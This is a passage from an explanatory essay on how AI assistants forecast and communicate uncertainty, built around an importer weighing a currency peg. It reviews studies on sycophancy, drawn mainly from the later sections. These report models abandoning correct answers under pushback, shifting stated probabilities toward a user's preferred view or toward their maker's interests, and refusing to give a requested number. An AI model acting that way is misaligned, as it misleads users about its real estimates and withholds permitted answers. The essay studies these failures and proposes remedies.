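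In the third error, *definition drift*, the forecaster answers a different question from the one asked. When asked whether "MATS applications" would open in March, a model without news correctly took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opens applications that month. With news extracts, which were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model forecast the wrong event. The importer could run into a subtler version if an article used "devaluation" to mean a fall in the black-market rate, which can go on for months while the official peg holds.

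All four models date from 2025. The best current systems search for news themselves and forecast nearly as well as professionals on tournament questions, so they must have become better at handling news. It is less clear how far that skill extends to unusual questions, and Alexander lists this among the main things researchers still have to learn.

### Symptoms to look for in an answer

A user can't see how a model weighed the evidence, but several of these errors leave signs in the text:

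| Sign in the answer | Likely error | What to ask or check |
|---|---|---|
| The only support is a long record, such as "the peg has held for 20 years" | Trusting an old base rate | What has kept the peg in place, and has any of it changed? |
| The 90th percentile is impossible, such as more infections than people | Extending growth too far | Compare it with the population, the reserves or the size of the market |
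| The text mentions a possible turning point, but every percentile continues the trend | Leaving a known risk out of the numbers | What probability does the turning point get, and where would the value end up? |
| The forecast lies midway between two trends | Averaging outcomes that exclude each other | Ask for a forecast under each trend, with a probability for each |
| The evidence consists of words like "likely" or "considering" | Treating rumours as decisions | Find the decision and the date it takes effect |
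| One article moves the forecast by 20 points or more | Giving recent news too much weight | How much more likely was this news if the regime had changed? |
| The answer uses a different term from the question | Definition drift | Restate exactly what would count as a yes |
| An unlikely event gets 10% or more, with no stated cause | Overestimating rare events | Count how often it has happened in similar cases |

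The third sign is the easiest to miss because an answer that discusses the risk looks balanced. In the Brazilian case, the text mentioned currency reform, but the percentiles did not account for it. A reviewer should therefore read the percentiles first, then check whether any of them could result from the risks described in the text.

None of these signs proves that a forecast is wrong. In August 2025, a prediction that AI would score 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026 would have looked like a trend extended much too far. A reviewer could reasonably have asked what would drive such rapid progress and what might stop it, but should not have lowered the number just because it looked extreme.

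## Telling the user that the pattern may have changed

After an assistant estimates an 11% chance that the peg will break, it has to tell the importer in a way that helps them decide whether to pay for protection. It should explain why the estimate is higher than the 20-year record suggests, because the importer may know something about the reason. It should also keep any warnings short enough that the importer can easily find the number.

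### The parts of a good answer

A good answer starts with what the user already knows and moves on to what may be new:

1. The forecast that the past record supports.
2. What may have changed, and the evidence for it.
3. How likely it is that the regime has changed.
4. The forecast if the old pattern still holds, and the forecast if it doesn't.
5. The combined probability, with a range.
6. What to watch for, and when to ask again.

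If the answer is long, the combined probability should also go at the top, for users who read only the first line.

Here is a poor answer to the importer's question about the next 12 months:

> The peg has held for 20 years, so it is very unlikely to break in the next 12 months. However, currency markets can be unpredictable, and past performance doesn't guarantee future results. Higher interest rates abroad and falling reserves may put some pressure on the peg, so it would be wise to watch the situation.

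A better answer starts from the same situation:

> The peg has held for 20 years, and if nothing had changed, the chance of a break in the next 12 months would be about 2%. But since interest rates rose abroad, the central bank has been losing 5.5 billion dollars of reserves a month instead of 2.5 billion. At that rate, its remaining 44 billion will run out in eight months, before your bill is due. I think there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the peg is in serious trouble, and if it is, the chance of a break is about 40%. That makes the overall chance about 11%, though anything from 6% to 17% would be reasonable. A break might take the rate to 12 and your bill from 8 million to 12 million. Paying the bank 320,000 to fix the rate would lower your average cost if the chance of a break is above 8%. If the next monthly figures show a loss below 3.7 billion, I would cut the chance to about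 6%, and if they show another loss of 5.5 billion or more, I would raise it to about 20%. I suggest asking me again then, or at once if the government restricts purchases of dollars.

"Very unlikely" could mean 2% or 11%, and the importer would make opposite decisions at those two probabilities. "Currency markets can be unpredictable" is true of every currency in every year. The poor answer mentions the reserves, but its forecast would read the same without them, so the importer can't tell how much they matter. In the better answer, the reserves raise the forecast from 2% to 11%.

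The better answer gives the two forecasts separately, so an importer who knows that a one-off debt payment caused the drain can go back to a forecast near 2%.

The better answer tells the importer which figure to watch and which two levels matter, while "Keep an eye on the situation" doesn't say what to look for. The 6% and 20% in the better answer are based on the same assumption as before, that a figure beyond either level is three times as likely under one regime as under the other.

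The poor answer also can't turn out wrong, because the assistant can point to its claim that a break was very unlikely if the peg holds, and to its mention of the pressure if the peg breaks.

### When to warn

A warning belongs in the answer when the possible change would move the forecast enough to alter the user's decision. If the decision changes at a probability $t$, the two-regime formula gives the smallest chance of a regime change that justifies a warning:

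$$q^* = \frac{t - p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}$$

For the importer, the threshold is $(0.08 - 0.02)/(0.40 - 0.02)$, or about 16%. Before the news about reserves, the chance that the peg was in trouble was 5% and the combined forecast was about 4%, so the importer didn't need a warning. The news raised that chance to 24%, so now they do. Since these estimates are rough, the assistant should also warn when only part of the reasonable range is above the threshold.

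The same evidence can deserve a warning for one user and not for another:

| Fee for protection | Break-even chance | Best choice at 2% | Best choice at 11% | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1% | Buy | Buy | No |
| 320,000 | 8% | Don't buy | Buy | Yes |
| 1.2 million | 30% | Don't buy | Don't buy | No |

The rule determines only how much the assistant explains. The forecast should be 11% in all three cases, because quoting 2% would be wrong even when it does no harm.

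The assistant often won't know the fee, but it can ask, or work out which fees would make the warning change the decision. Protection would save the importer 4 million if the peg broke, so on average it is worth up to 80,000 at a 2% chance and up to 440,000 at 11%. The warning matters to anyone whose bank charges between those amounts. If the user has no apparent decision to make, the developer has to set an arbitrary default cutoff, such as warning when the possible change at least doubles the probability.

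#### Why a standard caveat doesn't help

Adding "past patterns may not continue" to every forecast, as some developers might prefer, gives the user no evidence about whether the pattern has changed, because the caveat appears either way. By Bayes' rule, a user who thought there was a 5% chance of a change before reading the caveat should still think so afterward.

In the earlier example of 100 pegs, eight of the 20 shaky ones and two of the 80 solid ones break within a year. If the assistant warns only about the shaky pegs, 40% of the pegs with a warning break, compared with 2.5% of the others. If it warns about all 100, 10% of the pegs with a warning break, which is the base rate. Warning about the shaky pegs and half the solid ones would catch one more break than warning about the shaky pegs alone, but only 15% of the pegs with a warning would break.

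*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) notes that users often accept wrong answers uncritically, even though the major chatbots all warn that they can make mistakes. The warnings may still have some effect, since users might check even less without them.

### Probability words

In 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Philip Tetlock gave the same range for "a distinct possibility" at a June conference reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026). He added that prominent experts have little reason to be clearer, because they can lose status if an explicit number proves wrong.

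Kent proposed fixing the meaning of each phrase, and two large organisations now do so. Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, sets the standard for US intelligence analysts, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale for its reports. The importer's two numbers come out differently on each:

| Scale | Words for 2% | Words for 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Kent (1964) | Almost certainly not (about 2–12%) | Almost certainly not (about 2–12%) |
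| ICD 203 | Almost no chance (1–5%) | Very unlikely (5–20%) |
| IPCC | Extremely unlikely (0–5%) | Unlikely (0–33%) |

On Kent's scale, the effect of the reserves doesn't change the wording. On the other two scales it does, but the words for 11% also cover probabilities below the importer's 8% break-even point. The scales conflict too, since "very unlikely" means 5–20% to an American intelligence analyst and at most 10% to the IPCC.

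A published scale of probability terms helps only readers who apply it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people tend to read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intends, and that printing the numerical range beside the words reduces this error. An assistant can give the range too, but the word then adds little.

ICD 203 also bars analysts from stating the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgment in the same sentence. "We have low confidence that a break is unlikely" could mean that a break is likely or that the evidence is thin. An assistant should follow the same rule, giving the 11% first and then explaining separately how confident it is in that estimate.

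### Numbers and ranges

Many experts avoid stating uncertainty because they expect people to trust them less if they do. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether this happens. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

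On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the words. The drop with the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the report's writers fell slightly with the words, from 4.55 to 4.19, and didn't fall with the range.

When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the words reduced it by 0.55. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, in some versions followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

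The experiments used facts about the present and recent past, so the results may not fully apply to forecasts. The phrase "somewhat higher or lower" also contains less information than a range, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using words instead of numbers. Still, the experiments give an assistant little reason to hide a range for fear of losing the user's trust.

Getting readers to use the range is harder. In the second experiment, doubling or halving its width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, because they had nothing to compare it with. "6% to 17%" may be equally meaningless to the importer until the assistant adds that protection is worthwhile above 8%. Adding a hedging word such as "estimated" or "around" didn't make people see a number as more uncertain either, so the importer would not learn from "an estimated 11%" how rough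 the figure is.

### Fan charts and scenarios

A forecast of a quantity over time, such as inflation over the next three years, needs more than one range. The Bank of England introduced the *fan chart* for this purpose in 1993. It shows the forecast as a line surrounded by shaded bands, which usually widen further into the future. Each band covers a stated share of the likely outcomes.

*Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) compared fan charts with five other formats, including point predictions, among 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts. Fan charts best conveyed both the central forecast and the uncertainty. The point prediction contained no information about uncertainty, but half of the public participants thought it showed little uncertainty. The other half correctly answered that they couldn't tell.

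The team then showed 1,600 people a central bank's inflation forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart, and asked them to make their own. Participants next saw the bank's forecast miss by a random amount in a random direction, and revised their own forecasts. At first, expectations were slightly steadier among people who had seen the single line. After a miss, expectations moved sharply, especially if inflation had moved away from the bank's target, but they moved less among people who had seen the fan chart. Those people also developed a more realistic sense of how uncertain inflation is.

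Those results support having any assistant that people consult repeatedly state its uncertainty, since some of its forecasts will be wrong. But a central bank values steady expectations for their own sake, while an assistant should aim for users to change their minds when the evidence changes.

A fan chart would work as badly for the peg as a single interval, because its bands would cover rates that neither outcome would produce. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements article, describes the same weakness in central banks' forecasts. In 2020, for example, the outlook depended on whether a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive in time, and a chart centred between the two outcomes would have been a poor guide.

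Scenarios work better in such cases because each one describes a separate path and its cause. About 45% of the 25 central banks in the article's sample published scenarios in 2025, up from about 25% before the pandemic. Almost three-quarters still published fan charts.

#### The Bank of England after Bernanke's review

After its forecasts missed badly in the early 2020s, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review them. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that other forecasters' accuracy had worsened by a similar amount. He recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts, which he said had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention. He wanted to replace them with a discussion of the risks, a record of past forecast errors and selected scenarios.

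He also criticised the habit of making each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one, because this can hide a change in the economy's structure. An assistant that answers the importer every month could fall into the same habit by starting from its previous answer.

The Bank has since acted on much of this. In January 2026 it published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which examines past errors. Its April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published after a conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, included three scenarios and no central forecast. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in scenarios A and B, and at over 6% in scenario C, where energy prices rose much further and wages and other prices followed. The July edition included a central projection again, alongside the scenarios.

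Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets the Bank's interest rates, argues in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026) that scenarios can't replace what the April approach left out, which was a view of the most likely path and the probabilities around it. He writes that "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there", because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone draws it. Bank staff had set energy prices in scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options prices, so a reader who gave each scenario a one-third chance would have overstated the risk of prices that high more than sixfold.

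The importer could make the same mistake. If the assistant described a sound peg and a troubled one without saying how likely each was, the importer might treat them as equally likely and put the chance of a break at 21% instead of 11%. Taylor suggests adding guidance on probabilities to the Bank's scenarios, and an assistant should always say how likely its own scenarios are.

The Bank's scenarios in his speech combined different energy prices with different wage and price responses. The strength of those responses made little difference to inflation in the first year, so it could not have been judged from early inflation figures. A useful warning sign has to differ between the scenarios soon enough for the user to act. Monthly reserve figures meet that requirement for the peg, unlike the exchange rate.

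### How people read uncertainty stated by a chatbot

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was correct for some participants and wrong for others. Some screenshots had no indicator of reliability, while others showed sources or indicated high or low confidence, for example with "85%" or "30%".

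Across all the formats that showed a confidence level, participants rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (an average of 3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). Once they learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points after a wrong answer, and it fell most when the wrong answer had been shown with high confidence.

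This may be partly because people don't agree on what "confidence" means. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that matched its source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its work. So an assistant should state the event and the time frame, as in "an 11% chance that the peg breaks within 12 months", instead of saying it is "89% confident".

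Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots may do better to err towards low confidence, because confident errors reduce trust the most. That would be a mistake for forecasts. If the assistant raised its estimate of the chance of a break from 11% to 20% to be safe, an importer whose bank charged 600,000 for protection would buy it, even though it is worth that price only when the chance is above 15%. Participants in the experiment gave their impressions of a single screenshot, with nothing at stake, so the indicators might matter more to someone making a real decision.

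Villavicencio and colleagues did ask people to decide. They gave 192 participants eight hard medical questions with AI answers that were right half the time, and let them check links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty score, while the others saw one for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

None of the displays improved accuracy. Participants who saw no display answered 65.7% of the questions correctly, while the other groups answered between 61.7% and 64.8% correctly. Some displays had the opposite of the intended effect. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and showing scores for each step reduced the share of questions on which people searched the web from 34% to 25%.

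The researchers deliberately used GPT-4o mini's scores without adjusting them, and such scores are often overconfident. Better-calibrated scores might have helped more. But the fall in web searches suggests that a detailed account of uncertainty can seem like a substitute for checking. The importer's assistant should therefore link to the central bank's reserve figures, so that the importer can easily check the number the warning depends on.

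## Answering a user who wants one number or more certainty

An importer who gets the full answer about the peg may reply, "Just tell me whether it will hold." The importer may want a figure for a budget, a shorter answer, or more confidence than the evidence supports. An impatient reply might also contain a fact the assistant didn't have, and only such a fact would be a reason to change the forecast.

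| What the user wants | Example | What the assistant should do | Chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure to use | "I need one number for my budget" | Find out what an error would cost, and give the figure that suits | Stays at 11% |
| A shorter answer | "Skip the caveats" | Cut the explanation and keep the probability | Stays at 11% |
| More confidence | "Stop hedging and say it's safe" | Keep the forecast and name the evidence that would change it | Stays at 11% |
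| A correction | "The bank lost only 3.2 billion last month" | Check the figure and update | Falls to about 6% |

The assistant can easily cut the caveats and still express its uncertainty, because a probability takes up almost no room. "Probably yes, 89%" answers the importer's question and shows how much doubt remains. "Yes, it should hold" is no shorter in practice, and the importer couldn't tell from it whether the chance was 89% or 99%.

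To tell pressure from evidence, the assistant can ask whether the user's message would be more likely in one regime than in the other. Suppose 80% of importers would call the peg safe if it were sound, and 70% would if it were in trouble. By Bayes' rule, hearing one importer call it safe lowers the chance of a break from 11% to 10%. If the same importer repeats it, the chance stays at 10%.

An argument that exposes a mistake can also justify changing the forecast, even without new facts. If the importer points out that the assistant counted one central bank release twice, the assistant should remove the second count. In the earlier example, that would lower the forecast from 27% back to 11%.

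Refusing to give any number is also a failure, and Anthropic's phrase "epistemic cowardice" applies to it. The importer still has to decide whether to buy protection, so a refusal leaves them to use their own number, which is probably worse. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI models, asked models for the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years and requested "just one number". Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave one in only 14% to 43% of replies, under a strict count that excluded ranges and hedges.

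The forecasting prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing AI forecasters, rules out "Uncertain" as an answer and directs the model to express its doubt through the probabilities. If a question is too vague for a probability, such as "Will the economy be all right?", the assistant can pick a measurable version, tell the user which one, and give a number for it.

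### Which single number to give

A user who asks for "the forecast" of a quantity such as inflation hasn't fully specified what they want. Tilmann Gneiting argued in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that anyone requesting a single-number forecast should say how they will score it or which feature of the probability distribution they want, such as its mean. Otherwise, two honest forecasters with the same beliefs can give different numbers.

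Suppose each point by which the figure is too low costs the user $a$, and each point by which it is too high costs $b$. As with pinball loss, the best figure is the $x$ for which

$$F(x) = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that the outcome is at or below $x$. With equal costs, the best figure is the median. If being too low costs nine times as much, it is the 90th percentile. If the cost grows with the square of the error, the mean is best. And if only an almost exact hit counts, the user should have the most likely value.

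In a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the median, the mean and the most likely value are the same. The possibility of a regime change makes them differ. Suppose an assistant gives an 80% chance that next year's inflation comes from the present regime, with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and a 20% chance that it comes from a new one, with a mean of 7% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The most likely value is then about 2%, the median is 2.3%, and the mean is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 7 = 3.0\%$. The 90th percentile is 7%, because almost every outcome in the present regime and half of those in the new one fall below that.

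| Figure given | Average error | Average squared error | Average cost if too low is nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.64 | 6.6 | 12.2 |
| 2.3% | **1.61** | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| 3.0% | 1.74 | **5.6** | 8.7 |
| 7.0% | 4.32 | 21.6 | **5.6** |

Each figure suits a different user, and one clause is enough to stop that user from misreading it:

| User | Figure | Clause to add |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist who wants the most likely outcome | 2% | "with a one-in-five chance of a new regime centred on 7%" |
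| An analyst whose errors cost the same in either direction | 2.3% | "as likely to be too high as too low, but the misses on the high side could be much bigger" |
| A pension fund estimating the average cost of payments that rise with prices | 3.0% | "an average of two very different outcomes" |
| A charity that must cover an inflation-linked rent from a fixed grant | 7% | "a safety margin that should be enough nine times in ten" |

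The charity's figure depends most on the estimated chance of regime change. If the chance of the new regime is 10% instead of 20%, the median falls only to 2.1% and the mean to 2.5%, but the 90th percentile drops from 7% to 4.3%. An assistant that gives a high percentile should therefore be ready to explain how likely it thinks the new regime is.

A single exchange rate is an even worse summary for the peg. With an 89% chance that the rate stays at 8 and an 11% chance that the peg breaks and the rate goes to 12, the median is 8 and the mean is 8.44. The 90th percentile is 12, but it would be 8 if the chance of a break were 9%. The probability of a break is more useful to the importer, who can compare it with the 8% at which protection becomes worth buying.

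If the user hasn't said what the figure is for, the assistant can ask. If asking isn't practical, the median is a reasonable default as long as the assistant also mentions the other regime, as in "2.3%, but with a one-in-five chance of something nearer 7%."

### How often models give way

A user who dislikes a number may push back on it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) tested how six models from 2024 and 2025 respond to pushback. Each model judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then received a follow-up message. "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" changed 4% to 11% of the answers, depending on the model. A message claiming that the opposite was true changed 15% to 34%. Jittham calls such follow-ups agentic scaffolding because AI agents also receive feedback partway through a task, but the tested models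 used no tools and did no planning.

On average, the contradiction turned 19.4% of answers from right to wrong and only 6.1% from wrong to right. Those figures imply that accuracy fell by 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3, so the exact figures are doubtful. The models also started at only about 60% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%, so many of the answers they gave up may have been little better than guesses.

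In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (October 2026), Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied which claims make a model give in. They asked eight newer models 200 questions with reasoning switched off, then sent three messages pushing a particular answer, which was wrong whenever a correct answer existed.

| What the user pushed | How often the model ended up endorsing it |
|---|---|
| A false fact, such as water boiling at 110°C | 1.3% |
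| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 12 or 16 clues to refute | 48.0% |
| An exact value for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| A position on a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice between two reasonable options | 77.0% |

So yielding depended heavily on how hard the claim was to check and hardly at all on the persuasion tactic. Plain repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations, emotional appeals in 13.2%, and fallacies such as appeals to authority in 12.9%.

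On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't reliably solve the puzzle and 3.5% of the time when they could. Two of the models also ran with maximum reasoning, and their rates on these puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Forecasts may be especially exposed to pressure because nobody can check them until the outcome arrives. Yang and colleagues didn't test forecasts, so this is an inference, and their result for unmeasured quantities counts against it. Models conceded only 8.0% of those, although the rate ranged from zero for two models to 35.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. But a model can decline to say exactly how many stars a galaxy has because nobody has counted them, while a forecaster has to give some number and can move from 11% to 6% without saying anything obviously false. I therefore expect forecasts to be easier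 to shift than star counts, but this needs testing.

Huang and Zhang (2026) provide some indirect support in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They repeatedly asked frontier models for verdicts on short moral scenarios to find the ones where each model's answers varied. A fairly confident opposing opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on those scenarios than on ones where the model always gave the same answer.

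Huang and Zhang's results also limit what can be concluded from Yang and colleagues' finding about tactics. Every message in Yang and colleagues' experiment named the answer the user wanted, and only the framing varied. Huang and Zhang compared naming the opposite answer with merely disputing the model's answer, and found that some models were more vulnerable to the first and others to the second. Naming the opposite answer raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of changed verdicts by 25.5 points, while a mild objection raised it by only 4.0. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found that the form of pressure also matters in models that handle images as well as text. A developer who tests only "Are you sure?" could therefore miss a serious weakness.

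In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most of the small post-trained models they tested gave up answers they were confident in about as readily as answers they were unsure of. This looks more like obedience than a response to evidence. The next section covers how developers can train against it.

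### How far stated probabilities move

A count of changed answers would miss a forecast that drifts from 11% to 7%. Several studies measure the drift directly.

Phan and colleagues also asked models for seven forecasts on topics other than the AI bubble, such as the chance that regulators approve a treatment halting Alzheimer's disease by 2040. In some prompts the user claimed to work in the field and to expect the event, and in others to doubt it. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved their forecasts 1% to 7% of the way to 100% when the user expected the event, but 22% to 34% of the way to 0% when the user doubted it. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved about half the distance in either direction. For example, a forecast of 60% that moves 30% of the way to 0% drops to 42%.

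A small shift could be reasonable, since someone who works in the field might know something relevant. But the users gave only a job title and no reasons, and 18 points is a large shift to make on that basis. Phan and colleagues chose these questions because models had changed their answers to them in earlier tests, so the results show that such shifts happen but not how often.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) tested 18 models on 349 factual claims. It measured how far the belief a model expresses in ordinary prose follows the belief in the user's prompt. A score of 20 means the model's log-odds move a fifth as far as the user's. In conversation, the current flagship models scored from about zero (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, their scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19.

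Even a score of 19 would matter to the importer. Suppose that instead of asking whether the peg will hold, the importer writes, "Draft a note to my boss explaining why we don't need protection." If that wording moves the implied belief from neutral to 90% confident that the peg will hold, a model with a score of 19 would lower its estimate of the chance of a break from 11% to 7.5%, below the 8% at which protection pays. A model with a score of 70 would lower it to 2.6%. These are average scores applied to a single case, but they suggest that an assistant should check the premise of a writing task as carefully as it would answer a direct question.

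*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates deference to the user from a fair response to evidence by attributing the same opinion to the user in some prompts and to a third party in others. GPT-4o mini's estimates shifted by 0.32 in log-odds when the opinion was a third party's, and by only 0.08 more when it was the user's. The smallest Llama model tested barely responded to a third party's opinion but shifted by 1.16 when the opinion was the user's, enough to raise a probability from 11% to 28%. These models are small and dated, but the comparison is a good one for developers to copy.

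Details other than the user's opinion can also shift an estimate. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that the AI bubble would burst, in prompts where the user mentioned planning to invest in one AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when it was another firm. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. Betley and colleagues attribute Claude's shift to the model's own values rather than to sycophancy.

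A user who sees only the final number can't detect any of this. The simplest precaution is to ask for the forecast in a new conversation, without mentioning what they have at stake or which answer they prefer.

### Writing the forecast down before reading the reply

An assistant can also protect a forecast by recording the reasons for it before the user objects. Bui (2026) tested this on five Gemini models in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*. The phrase "Thinking-in-Bets" comes from a book by the former poker player Annie Duke, who advises people to write down what they believe, and how strongly, before they learn how a decision turned out.

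After finishing its work and before seeing the user's next message, the assistant privately lists its main claims, the evidence for each, and its confidence in them. It then compares the message with the list. If the user objects vaguely to a well-supported claim, the assistant keeps the claim and asks what exactly failed. If the objection is specific, it checks the objection. If it already had little confidence in the claim, it asks for details or fixes the problem.

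In one experiment the models had written reports or calculations, most of them correct. A simulated user then gave mistaken criticism of the correct ones and valid criticism of the faulty ones:

| Method | Correct work spoiled after mistaken criticism | Faulty work fixed after valid criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 54.7% | 96% |
| Checklist written after reading the criticism | 45.3% | 96% |
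| Checklist written before reading it | 12.0% | 92% |

Most of the difference came from writing the checklist before the model read the complaint, because a model that has already read a complaint tends to write a checklist that agrees with it. In a separate test on computer code, a complaint that named no fault lowered the models' confidence in correct and incorrect work by about the same amount. With the checklist, the share of correct judgments that the models reversed in that test fell from 12.2% to 0.02%.

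Simply telling a model to stick to its answer worked less well. On hard academic questions, stronger instructions made the models reject more of the mistaken hints, but also more of the valid ones.

Bui used simulated users and only Google's models, and none of the eight benchmarks involved forecasting. The checklist works best when it records real checks, such as a test that the code passed. On a financial task, smaller models often started with a wrong calculation, and keeping that calculation after a helpful hint made them less accurate. In long coding sessions, a model sometimes copied a mistaken complaint into its next checklist as if it were a fact.

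A forecasting assistant can't check the outcome, but it can check some of the inputs. For the peg, its record might be:

- Reserves are 44 billion dollars and falling by 5.5 billion a month. (Checked against the central bank's figures.)
- The chance that the peg is in serious trouble is 24%. (A judgment, and anything from 10% to 40% would be reasonable.)
- If it is in trouble, the chance of a break within a year is 40%. (Based on only ten similar pegs.)
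- A monthly loss below 3.7 billion would cut the overall forecast from 11% to about 6%. Another loss of 5.5 billion or more would raise it to about 20%.

The last entry adds to Bui's method, which keeps or changes each claim depending on whether confidence in it is above 50%. A probability should change by degrees, so the assistant needs to record in advance how much particular evidence would change it.

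### Three rounds of pressure

With that record in place, suppose the importer has just received the 11% forecast and doesn't like it.

The importer writes, "Are you sure? It's lasted 20 years, and everyone in my trade says it's safe." The assistant answers, "I'm still at 11%. I've already taken the 20 years into account, and I'd have said about 4% before the news about the reserves. Do your colleagues know something about the reserves that the central bank hasn't published?"

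The importer tries again, saying, "My boss hates percentages. Just say it will hold." The assistant replies, "The peg will probably hold, but I can't promise that, because the chance of a break is still 11%. You could tell your boss that it will probably hold, but the risk is high enough to justify spending 320,000 on protection." The assistant changes the wording to suit the boss but keeps the same forecast.

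Then the importer returns and says, "New figures came out this morning. The bank lost only 3.2 billion last month." The assistant looks up the release, confirms the number and answers, "That lowers my forecast from 11% to about 6%. I said a loss below 3.7 billion would do that, because a loss that small is three times as likely if the peg is sound as if it isn't. Protection at 320,000 no longer lowers your average cost. But any forecast from 3% to 9% would be reasonable, so I'd still buy protection if a bill of 12 million would ruin you."

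The new figure divides the odds of trouble by three, from 24 to 76 down to 8 to 76, so the chance of trouble falls from 24% to 9.5%:

$$P(\text{break}) = 0.905 \times 0.02 + 0.095 \times 0.40 \approx 5.6\%$$

The importer might instead have heard the figure from a colleague when the assistant couldn't look it up. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) examines whether models treat reported information differently from information they know to be true. They should. If the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the colleague is right, and its forecast would otherwise stay at 11%, the new forecast is $0.7 \times 5.6\% + 0.3 \times 11\%$, or about 7%. The assistant should say that this forecast is provisional until the official figure can be checked.

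### When the software accepts only one number

Some developers instruct the model to return a single number with no explanation, for example when it fills in a spreadsheet or sends its output to another program.

A single number works well for a yes-or-no event, because the probability expresses the doubt. The model should return 0.11 and not round it to zero to look decisive. A field that accepts only "yes" or "no" loses much more information. With the same forecast, the model should answer no to "Will the peg break?" but yes to "Should the importer buy protection at 320,000?" A developer who needs a one-word answer should therefore ask about the decision and supply the costs.

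When the forecast is for a quantity, the developer has to specify which number to return. "Return next year's inflation" could produce 2, 2.3, 3.0 or 7 from the same forecast, and a program that mixes these up will give bad results without a visible error. "Return the median forecast of consumer price inflation for the next calendar year, in percent" is much less ambiguous. The developer can then print a fixed explanation beside the figure, such as "equally likely to be too high or too low".

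A fixed explanation can't show that the chance of a regime change has just risen from 5% to 24%, so a few extra fields are worth including. In the inflation example, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 0.8%, 2.3% and 7.0%, which is enough to show that the risk is mostly on the high side.

The model shouldn't return a number it doesn't believe just to follow a format instruction. Sometimes no number would be honest, for example if the program asks for the chance that a peg will break next year and the peg already broke in June. The developer should provide an error code for such cases and check how often the model uses it, because the model could also use it to avoid questions that are merely difficult.

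## Training a model to report uncertainty honestly

A developer can ask for honest forecasts in a prompt, but habits from training can work against it. Many of those habits come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes answers, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the reasoning behind high-scoring answers more likely. Whether the model learns to admit doubt depends on how the program scores answers that admit it.

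### Why right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing

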